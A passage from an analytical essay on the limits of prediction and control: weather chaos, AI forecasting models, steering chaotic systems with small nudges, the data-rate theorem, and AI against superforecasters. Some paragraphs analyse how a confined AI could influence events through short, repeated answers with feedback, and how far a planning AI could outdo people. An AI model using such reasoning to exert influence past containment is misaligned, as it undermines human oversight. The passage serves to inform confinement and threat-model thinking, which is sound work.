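Three years later the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a mechanism that would make the limit much harder to push back than pinball's. The atmosphere contains motion on every scale, from gusts to continent-wide pressure systems, and errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors take four days to spread from features 500 km across to features of 1,000 km, two days from 250 km to 500 km, one day from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. A forecaster who eliminates errors at smaller and smaller scales gains four days,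 then two, then one, then half a day. The total never exceeds eight days, even with almost perfect measurements. In pinball, by contrast, every thousandfold gain in precision adds the same 4.3 bounces. Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out important processes, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it estimates the number of days.

More realistic models have given similar numbers. In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019), Zhang and Emanuel used two modern global models and concluded that a nearly perfect model with a tenth of the current error in its starting conditions would extend forecasts by five days at best. Penn State, where Zhang worked, announced at the time that reliable daily forecasts for the mid-latitudes reached nine or ten days and that the limit was about two weeks. On these figures, forecasters with supercomputers could already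 predict the weather about two thirds as far ahead as the limit allows.

Forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate over the decades. Heninger and Johnson guess in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that the rate has been steady because computing power grows exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder.

### An extra day of warning for hurricanes

AI has since improved forecasts for periods well short of the two-week limit. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) presented a model that predicts a tropical cyclone's path, its strength and how far its winds will extend. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. According to Google DeepMind's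 *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), progress on this scale had previously taken about a decade. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reported in September that, for the second season in a row, DeepMind's model was predicting storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

Three days is well short of two weeks, so these results do not show that the limit is wrong. They do show that short-range forecasts could still improve a good deal, even after specialists with excellent equipment had worked on the problem for decades. The specialists had also wrongly believed that predicting a storm's strength required a very fine grid, because the processes that drive it are concentrated around the storm's core. The new model uses a 28 km grid, and a smaller version does well with 111 km. Google DeepMind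 says that why such coarse grids work is an open research question. The results support critics of the argument from chaos, since even a famously chaotic system still had predictable structure left to find.

### Testing the limit with AI models

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit directly. They used GraphCast, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, on weather that had already happened. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, an algorithm adjusted the description of the initial atmosphere until GraphCast's forecast matched the next two weeks of real weather as closely as possible. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases the researchers fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of at least 0.6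 between the predicted and actual departures from normal.

Vonich and Hakim take this as evidence that large weather patterns are predictable for much longer than two weeks, and that small-scale errors may affect them only weakly. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. The method shows that some starting point makes GraphCast follow the real weather, but that starting point may not have been closer to the true state of the atmosphere.

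Some evidence supports the more hopeful reading. The starting conditions contain only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they have to reproduce, so they can't just store the answer. On average, the adjustments also strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which other evidence suggests the original data underestimate. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment must therefore have been making up for GraphCast's own faults.

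Their next study weakened the case further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. A correction with just 1,536 adjustable numbers cut the error at ten days by 71 per cent. One with 90,112 cut it by 86 per cent, about as much as changing the starting conditions had done. If two such different corrections fit the past about equally well, we can't tell from the fit which one was needed. A version with a new correction for every day of the forecast fitted better still. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this makes their earlier interpretation less certain, because they can't tell how much of the improvement is real correction and how much is overfitting to the accidents of one particular stretch of weather.

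Current AI models may also be unable to test the limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. They trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. When they ran each version by itself, the 24-hour one gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much as they do in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

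The same team trained AI models to run the weather backwards, which ought to be practically impossible because friction and mixing erase traces of the past. One model still predicted earlier weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a matching model that ran forwards. It had evidently learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. This helps forecasting, because the models capture the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions bring.

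*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. It too concluded that the models poorly reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. Its evidence comes from a single starting date, and the failure was clearest in one model, NeuralGCM. In the other three, the small-scale differences between forecasts were so large at the start that they had little room to grow.

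A model that lacks the mechanism thought to cause the limit can't provide strong evidence that the limit doesn't exist. Vonich and Hakim did compare GraphCast with the real atmosphere rather than with another run of the model, but they had also fitted each forecast to the weather it was supposed to predict. The two-week limit is still the best estimate for forecasts of particular days, though it rests on models and has no proof like the one for the pinball table. If it is right, even a perfect forecaster could predict only four or five days further ahead than the forecasts of 2019.

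Averages remain predictable for longer. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes GEM-2, an AI model whose skill drops quickly for the first 10 to 15 days and slowly after that. Its forecasts of a single day's average wind speed stay at least slightly better than historical averages for 30 to 40 days, and its forecasts of a whole week's average for 50 to 60 days. Any mind would be gambling on a plan that needs a storm on a particular Tuesday six weeks away, but a plan that needs only a windier week than usual could have slightly better odds than the historical record alone would give.

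## The Lorenz model and a simulated typhoon: steering chaos with small corrections

Each bounce on the pinball table multiplies any difference by five, so an error of one atom's width ruins a plan after 12 bounces. The same multiplication applies to deliberate changes. If a player could shift the ball by an atom's width, its position 12 bounces later would change by more than 2 cm, enough to make it hit a disk it would otherwise have missed. Moving the ball that far directly would take a shift more than 200 million times larger.

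A blind player can't use this, because nobody knows the ball's path well enough to say which tiny shift will have the desired effect 12 bounces later. But a player who can watch the ball and push it repeatedly doesn't need to predict that far ahead. Each push only has to be right for the next few bounces, and the following push can correct any remaining error.

Physicists worked out ways to steer chaotic systems with small pushes in the early 1990s. In one simulation in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), well-chosen pushes brought a system close to a chosen state in about 10 units of time, when it would typically have taken 10^10 without them. The same year, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories*, reported the first experiment that used a chaotic system's sensitivity to steer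 it quickly to a chosen state. The state had to be one the system could reach, because small pushes can only select among the things a chaotic system is able to do.

### Keeping the Lorenz model on one wing

Edward Lorenz, who proposed the mechanism behind the two-week forecast limit, had earlier published a much simpler model of a layer of moving air, with only three variables. Plotted against one another, the variables trace a shape like a butterfly. The state circles one wing several times, then crosses to the other and later back, at times that are hard to predict.

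Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the model on one wing. They ran one copy of it as "nature", which their controller could measure only roughly. An orbit of a wing took about 75 time steps on average, and the controller worked in a cycle:

1. Every eight steps it receives measurements of the three variables, with random errors of typically 1.4 units each. By combining them with its earlier forecasts, it estimates the true state to within about 0.32 units.
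2. From this estimate it runs three forecasts, which start from slightly different states that are equally likely to be right.
3. If all three forecasts stay on the chosen wing, it does nothing until the next measurement.
4. If any forecast crosses over, the controller compares it with one that stays. The difference between the two gives the direction of a nudge. The controller scales the nudge to a fixed small size and applies one to nature at each of the next seven steps.
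5. At the eighth step it measures again and starts over.

For each setting, such as a nudge size or forecast length, Miyoshi and Sun did 40 runs of 8,000 steps, or a little over 100 orbits. A run succeeded only if nature stayed on one wing throughout. With forecasts four orbits long, nudges of just over 0.04 units to a single variable worked. That is an eighth of the error in the controller's own estimate and about 3 per cent of the typical measurement error, far too small to show up in the next measurement. According to Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system*, long enough forecasts kept the system on one wing at least 80 per cent of the time.

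Nudging the system in random directions didn't work. Forecasts shorter than about 2.5 orbits rarely worked either, because a change of wing takes about 2.3 orbits to develop and a shorter forecast gives the warning too late. Feedback therefore reduces how far ahead a controller must predict, but the controller must still predict further ahead than the time a problem takes to develop.

Nudges of 0.02 units were usually too weak, while larger ones did not always do better than moderate ones. To find out which nudges mattered, Miyoshi and Sun repeated the runs without some of them, which required knowing nature's future. Many nudges had been false alarms, because nature would have stayed on the wing anyway. Leaving these out made little difference when the nudges were small. But success rates fell sharply without the nudges that had each failed to prevent a crossing. Small nudges evidently add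 up over several cycles, and a controller that stopped after one failure would lose most of their effect.

### A weaker typhoon

People have tried to weaken real hurricanes by seeding their clouds since Project Cirrus, which ran from 1947 to 1952. In 1961 an aircraft carried silver iodide into Tropical Cyclone Esther. The two decades of trials that followed, called Project Stormfury, never confirmed that seeding works.

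*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied a method like Miyoshi and Sun's to a detailed simulation of a cyclone, with grid cells 5 km across. Again, one simulation stood in for the real atmosphere, and the controller had only imperfect measurements of it. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts and could then remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the eye.

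The controller aimed to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 hPa to 960. It treated the target as a measurement from an hour in the future. Weather agencies routinely adjust their estimate of the present atmosphere to fit new measurements. The controller used the same mathematics to find the smallest change to the present storm that would bring the forecasts closer to 960 hPa, and the simulation then made that change to the storm that stood in for nature.

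Sawada and colleagues tried six versions. The least selective dried nearly every grid cell around the centre. The others kept only the changes that were largest relative to the uncertainty at each point. Five of the six weakened the storm by similar amounts, though the more selective ones took longer. The most selective version failed. It kept only changes at least 95 per cent as large as the largest. The successful selective versions dried patches about 250 km from the centre, changing their position around the storm from hour to hour. This weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, which release the heat that drives the winds.

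Each hourly intervention could cover less than 1,000 square km. An earlier study found that cooling the sea surface would require treating about 100,000 square km, and concluded that the idea was infeasible. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since 72 separate patches of 1,000 square km would cover 72,000 square km in total. Feedback mainly reduces the area that has to be treated at one time.

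The pushes are also not small in the way Miyoshi and Sun's were. They dry the air near the surface by about 0.5 grams per kilogram. The lowest 500 metres of air over 1,000 square km weigh about 600 million tonnes, so drying that air means removing some 300,000 tonnes of water in an hour. Sawada and colleagues compare the drying to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 per cent. Chemical films on the water have cut evaporation that much under ideal conditions, but nobody has shown that they would do so on a stormy ocean, or that crews could move them every hour.

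The storm was also idealised. It sat over a sea of uniform temperature, in surroundings that were the same in every direction. The controller forecast the storm with the same model that generated it, whereas a real forecaster's model is always wrong in some respects. Sawada and colleagues tested each version on only one storm. They say they aimed to offer a way of searching for interventions, not to show that cyclones are controllable.

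### Closer to real weather

*Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (Sawada, 2026) examines how weather flowing in from outside a region makes it harder to control the weather inside. Sawada simulated a chaotic pattern on a flat surface and tried to make it follow a chosen course. The pattern stayed on course when the actuators were spread over the whole surface and were numerous and strong enough. When Sawada put the same actuators only in a small square, the errors inside it shrank briefly, then grew again as disturbances arrived from the rest of the surface.

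The duration of control in such a region grows only with the logarithm of the actuators' strength, much as better aim adds only a few bounces in pinball. Sawada concludes that a weather controller should aim for a course that differs from the natural one only inside its region, and keep replacing that course with a new one. This works for a controller that constantly receives new observations, but not for someone who has to fix the whole plan in advance.

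Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast, an AI weather model, to plan one-time interventions against 219 cases of extreme rain from 2022. Each intervention altered the temperature and wind 12 hours before the forecast rain. The forecasts then showed less rain in the target area and more in neighboring areas. An older method, designed for attacking forecasting models, removed almost all the rain without increasing it nearby. Ueyama and colleagues consider that result unrealistic because the method exploits faults in the model.

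Any controller that plans with an imperfect model may find a push that changes the forecast but not the weather. This risk is particularly serious with AI weather models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that these models tend to lack the fast growth of small errors that control of chaos relies on. So far, controllers have reduced rain only in forecasts.

*A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (Kotsuki, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2026) describes an outdoor test of the feedback loop. In January 2026, the team directed an aircraft that dropped dry ice into clouds over Toyama Bay in Japan. A satellite took a picture every two and a half minutes, but the pictures reached the ground team five to ten minutes late. The aircraft had no internet connection, so the team had to describe the target by voice over a satellite phone. On 13 January they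 chose a growing cloud that lasted only about 20 minutes, so the pictures were up to half its lifetime out of date. The crew reached the cloud just before it began to break up by itself.

Kotsuki and colleagues showed that a few spoken instructions can guide an aircraft to a short-lived cloud. They used only 30 kg of dry ice, which their simulations had indicated was too little to matter, and they claim no effect on the weather. The simulated controllers had a much easier task, because they received prompt measurements and their pushes arrived exactly where and when they were intended.

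### The fewest bits that can hold an unstable system

None of these studies counts the bits that pass through the controller. Engineers do count them when they control machines over poor radio links, and they have proved a theorem, the data-rate theorem, that sets a minimum. If errors grow by a factor *a* each step, no controller can hold the system near a target with fewer than log₂ *a* bits per step.

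For a single variable the proof is short. Let the variable be a ball's sideways distance from the line it should follow, and suppose the controller knows only that this distance lies somewhere in an interval of width *w*. One step later the dynamics have stretched the interval to *aw*. The controller can push the ball, but a push moves the whole interval to the left or right without making it narrower. Only new information can narrow it. A message of *R* bits distinguishes at most 2^*R* cases, so the best it can do is divide the interval into 2^*R* equal pieces and identify the one that contains the ball. The width is then

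(*a* / 2^*R*) × *w*.

If the pieces are unequal, at least one is wider than this, and the ball may be in that one. After *n* steps the width is (*a* / 2^*R*)^*n* times what it was at the start. When 2^*R* is smaller than *a*, the width grows without limit, and eventually the ball can be anywhere. To prevent that, *R* must be at least log₂ *a*.

For the pinball table's growth factor of 5, the minimum is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits per bounce. If the player knows the ball's position at launch to within a tenth of a millimetre, smaller amounts of information only delay the loss of control:

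| Bits per bounce | Uncertainty after each bounce, compared with before | Bounces before it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1.25 times | 24 |
| 2.32 | the same | never |
| 3 | 0.63 times | never |

Random jolts make the requirement slightly stricter. If they add a width *b* at every step, the uncertainty of a controller that gets exactly log₂ *a* bits grows by *b* each time. If the controller gets *R* bits per step, and *R* is greater than log₂ *a*, the uncertainty settles at or below *b* / (1 − *a*/2^*R*). *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that when a controller must choose from the same number of messages at every step, the minimum number is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one. For the pinball table that is six, since five would be enough only if nothing ever jolted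 the ball.

When *a* is less than 2, one yes-or-no bit per step is enough, even if a jolt is occasionally enormous. In Kostina and colleagues' scheme, the bit usually indicates whether the state is to the left or right of the target. Every so often, it indicates whether the state has left the expected range. If it has, the controller stops pushing and widens the range until it contains the state again. A fixed delay in the messages doesn't raise the minimum number of bits, but errors keep growing while a message is on its way, so the system strays further from its target.

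The argument doesn't depend on how clever the controller is. Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, state the theorem without any limit on memory or processing. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, prove a version for a wide class of nonlinear systems near a chosen state, and assume little about the controller except that it can't see the future. The surroundings set a limit that more intelligence can't raise, because intelligence doesn't change how fast the dynamics stretch the interval or how many pieces a message can distinguish.

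The limit applies equally to a boxed system that sees everything but must send its instructions to a simple machine through a narrow channel. Engineers who know a system's equations already have schemes that work at rates arbitrarily close to the minimum, so a superintelligence could not hold the same system in place with noticeably fewer bits.

It might, however, choose a goal that needs fewer. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, studied how much information it takes to keep a chaotic system inside a region, without requiring it to be at any particular point. Only instability that would carry the system out of the region matters. Keeping a pinball somewhere on a table with walls takes no information, however chaotically it bounces. Miyoshi and Sun's controller seems to have benefited from something similar. The model moved only about half as far per step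 as usual under its nudges, which they take as a sign that the nudges were drawing it into a more stable part of the wing.

When errors can grow in several independent ways, the minimum data rate needed to stabilize a system is the sum of the minimum rates for each. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, describe the requirement as a race between the growth of errors and the information that arrives to reduce them. If a storm had 100 independent patterns of error, each doubling every day, stabilizing it would take at least 100 bits a day, or about one ten-word message. Sending that many bits would be easy, but it would be hard to find machinery that could push on 100 patterns of wind and moisture separately.

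### One message or a steady trickle

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers only the total information a controller uses. But controlling an unstable system requires a steady supply of information, so it matters a great deal whether a sender sends its bits all at once or over time.

Suppose two senders can each use 100 bits to steer the ball on the pinball table. The first sends them all before the launch. At 2.32 bits per bounce, that is enough to plan 43 bounces. But nobody can know the ball's starting position to better than about an atom's width, so the plan fails after 12 bounces and most of the message is wasted. The second sender watches the ball and sends three bits at each bounce. Its 100 bits last for 33 bounces, and it can continue for as long as the game does if the channel stays open. It only needs to know the ball's position to within a fraction of a millimetre.

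The AI that changes the world with one remark is in the first sender's position. An AI that gives a government department one short answer a day, and reads the news in between, is much more like the second. Its answers could be shorter than the remark and still achieve more, if somebody acts on them. People who want to confine such a system should consider how often it may answer, how long each answer is, and whether it needs to see the results. A daily yes or no adds up to only 365 bits a year, but a system that sees the results can use each answer to correct the effects of earlier ones.

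## Forecasting contests and the value of intelligence in long plans

A system that gives a government one short answer a day can correct yesterday's mistake, but it still has to judge which answers serve its goal. If the goal is ten years away, it has to predict how rivals, voters and markets will behave in the meantime. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches.

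Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can evaluate its result on its own merits. Designing a bridge is an example, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Setting a company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at much short-term work, including programming and hacking. They expect it to have a smaller advantage in strategy, because forecasts of complicated systems get worse the further ahead they reach, until a genius does no better than a competent person using a crude rule such as "much the same as last year".

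Barak later added a mathematical argument that complicated rules suffer more from noise than simple ones. Suppose a forecaster has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about any given fact. A prediction that depends on one fact will be right 90 per cent of the time, but one that depends on whether an odd or even number of ten facts are true will be right only 55 per cent of the time, because each error reverses it. A planner intelligent enough to discover such a complicated pattern therefore gains very little from it.

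Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI with long-term plans would not have an insurmountable advantage over people who use AI for short-term work. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI-run firm to have at most a small advantage.

One critic replied that society does not behave like the weather. The atmosphere stays within fixed bounds and its starting state eventually stops affecting it, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries. Barak answered that simple trends already predict this growth, and that the deviations from them are mostly noise over the long run. This is a good answer for forecasting the world economy, but a planner usually wants a larger share of the growth, and the overall trend doesn't determine who gets it.

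### Intelligence tests for Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their case with scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Among Swedish men, doctors and lawyers had higher average cognitive scores than mayors and chief executives, though the leaders' jobs paid more. Leaders do not come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean, as Barak and Edelman argue they would if quick information processing were the key to leading companies or countries.

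Leaders' modest average scores show that other things matter too, but they don't show that intelligence has stopped helping. Suppose success as a leader depends equally on four unrelated things: intelligence, charm, stamina and luck. People whose total is three standard deviations above average will, on average, be only 1.5 above average in intelligence. Raising their intelligence further would still help them as much as raising their charm by the same amount.

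The examinations also cover only the range of human ability. A much larger difference in intelligence might matter even if the difference between a clever mayor and a very clever one hardly does.

### Chollet's optimum

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks there may not be much room above the human range. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote in a series of statements posted in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith discusses on the blog Noahpinion. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing makes little difference.

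Chollet grants that individual humans are not quite at the optimum, and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall. But Chollet thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools, so a civilisation with notebooks and computers may already be close to the limit.

It is easy to accept that an optimum exists. Yudkowsky's bound on learning from evidence is one example, and it lies far above what any human investigator achieves. Chollet's claim also requires that people be close to the bound on the tasks that matter, and the image of the ball doesn't show how round the ball already is.

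Smith takes the idea seriously and had suggested something similar a year earlier, but gives several reasons why it might not limit AI's effects. People can build more data centres and run more copies, however intelligent each copy is. AI could also use sensors to learn the thousands of small tricks that expert factory workers use but can't explain. The reason most relevant to planning is what Smith calls "cloud laws", patterns too diffuse for a person to grasp or communicate but orderly enough to exploit. Language may be one example, since AI models write fluently even though linguists never found simple laws that would let a machine do so. If politics has such patterns, even the best human forecasters could be missing many of them.

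### Irreducible error and how to score a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI will be unable to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning error from randomness in the events themselves, and that humans already perform close to that limit. Scott Alexander quotes this reasoning in his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor give the same reason for their prediction about persuasion.

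Forecasting contests often measure error with the Brier score. A forecaster states a probability between 0 and 1, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a treaty an 80 per cent chance of being signed scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the parties sign it and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they don't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

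Now suppose that the treaty's real chance is 70 per cent. The forecaster who said 80 can expect to score

0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22,

while one who said exactly 70 can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No forecast does better than that. In general, if the real chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the irreducible error, or floor, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the chance. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second term is already small for trained people.

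### AI against superforecasters in 2026

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Barak and Edelman could still be right about plans that take decades, but skill evidently still helps beyond a few months.

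The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on market questions, which come from public prediction platforms, and dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the score as a difficulty-adjusted index on which an uninformed guess gets 50 per cent and perfect foresight gets 100. The index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score.

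The company Lightning Rod reported that in early July 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast led with an overall index of 69.3, and the company's own forecasting model was fourth with 67.7. Those figures correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104, a difference about equal to the penalty for saying 80 per cent when the treaty's real chance was 70.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the same month, ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters. On a preliminary list that counts only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above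 them.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. Of the questions they answered, 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions have resolved. The institute uses statistics to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

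Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result. Besides disputing the date, its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. It adds that the AI systems may be copying prediction markets. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In a Financial Times test on interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 per cent chance, the market a little over 90 and the AI at one point less than 90. The Fed cut rates, but a 90 per cent forecast then scores 0.01 and a 100 per cent forecast scores 0, so this single success is very weak evidence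 of better judgement.

The mix of questions is a bigger problem for long plans. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly dataset questions with the shortest time horizons.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a more up-to-date comparison. Each season it pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported these averages on 1 December:

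| Season | Bots' score per question | Bots' probability for an outcome the professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The last column expresses each average in terms of a single yes-or-no question. In summer 2026 the professionals' lead was far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935). Good Judgment cites Metaculus as showing that its professionals beat AI by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but is out of date. Individually, four of the professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

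Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions. An AI won the summer cup on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth. Luck can greatly affect the results of a contest with a few dozen questions and hundreds of human and bot entrants.

### Why a tie does not reveal the floor

No contest has shown AI clearly ahead of trained teams of people, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But a tie doesn't confirm their reason for making it. Each forecaster's expected score is the floor, which no forecaster can beat, plus a penalty for avoidable error. When everyone answers the same questions, the floor is the same for all of them, so subtracting one score from another removes it. Two forecasters who both average 0.12 are therefore tied whether the floor is 0.11, which leaves them almost nothing to gain, or 0.02, which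 makes five sixths of their error avoidable.

The floor also depends on what information a forecaster can get. If a hundred treaties each have a 70 per cent chance of success as far as anyone can tell from the newspapers, nobody who relies on newspapers can expect to score better than 0.21. But a forecaster might discover, perhaps by reading thousands of local documents, that half the treaties have a 90 per cent chance and the other half a 50 per cent chance. The best expected score would then fall to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25, because some of the apparent randomness was due to missing information.

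AI systems may be good at finding such documents. The forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best people. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that AI is now close, and gives the example of a system that read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. It can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week. Some of the systems' faults look easy to fix, such as failing to open certain web pages, which de Neufville takes as a sign that they are not near their ceiling. (De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, which built that system.)

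AI could also approach the human level for reasons unrelated to any floor. A system that copies market prices will tend to be about as accurate as the people who set them. Top human forecasters now use AI for research, so the people in these contests may be improving too. If AI and humans improve at the same rate, the gap between them stays the same while both scores move closer to the floor.

Some people have tried to estimate the floor from other evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses a 2010 study whose co-author Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting may be close to its limit. In the study, prediction markets had only 3 per cent less error than simple statistical models for sports results, and 6 per cent less for film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep matches even, for example by capping teams' spending on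 players. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at American football games between winning and losing teams. Markets still had only a small advantage, with an error of 13.0 compared with 13.5 for a model that used only win–loss records.

Geopolitics seems more predictable than sport. The best sports forecasts beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. The professionals' Brier score is still about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that error is irreducible.

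Alexander makes three rough guesses at how well the best possible AI could forecast, each assuming that AI's final lead over people will resemble some earlier advance, such as the improvement of chess programs since 1997. If a prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on the guess. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond top humans, and calls some of the underlying figures napkin maths. The numbers mainly illustrate how an AI could be much better than any person at forecasting and still be unsure about most individual events.

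Future contests could settle more than current ones. If AI moves well ahead of the best teams on fresh questions, people cannot have been at the floor. If AI stops improving at the human level, the floor could be the reason, but so could its dependence on human sources. Alexander expects the trend to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

### Getting more out of limited foresight

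Even if the floor is high, a plan doesn't have to depend on the events that are hardest to predict. Professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. Similarly, a company that can't tell which of two technologies will succeed can pay a little extra to buy a small stake in both, then expand the one that does well.

A small advantage in foresight can also grow through repetition. Suppose a gambler wins 54 per cent of bets at even odds and stakes 8 per cent of the current pot each time. The pot grows by an average of only about 0.3 per cent per bet, but after 1,000 bets it will typically have grown about 25-fold. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But compounding requires new opportunities, and successful betting uses them up. When Alexander asked whether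 the AI could do it again, the answer was no, because it had already taken the easy money.

Long plans can even make skill more valuable. Suppose every step of a plan must succeed, and each has the same independent chance of failing. If that chance is 10 per cent, a plan of about seven steps succeeds half the time. If a better planner reduces it to 1 per cent, the plan can have 69 steps at the same odds, and at 0.1 per cent it can have 693. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore allows a plan about ten times as long. On the pinball table, by contrast, a thousandfold improvement in aim added only 4.3 bounces. Returns to better reasoning can therefore be much higher than logarithmic, provided that better reasoning prevents the failures.

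In this calculation, irreducible error is the share of steps that fail however skilled the planner is. If that share is 5 per cent, even a perfect planner can take only about 13 steps before the plan's chance of success falls below half. But if the planner notices each failure and can try once more, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time. The plan can then have about 277 steps at the same odds. Feedback again makes longer plans possible, but only if failures are visible and can be undone. A company can relaunch a product that sold badly, while the leaders of a failed coup rarely get a second attempt.

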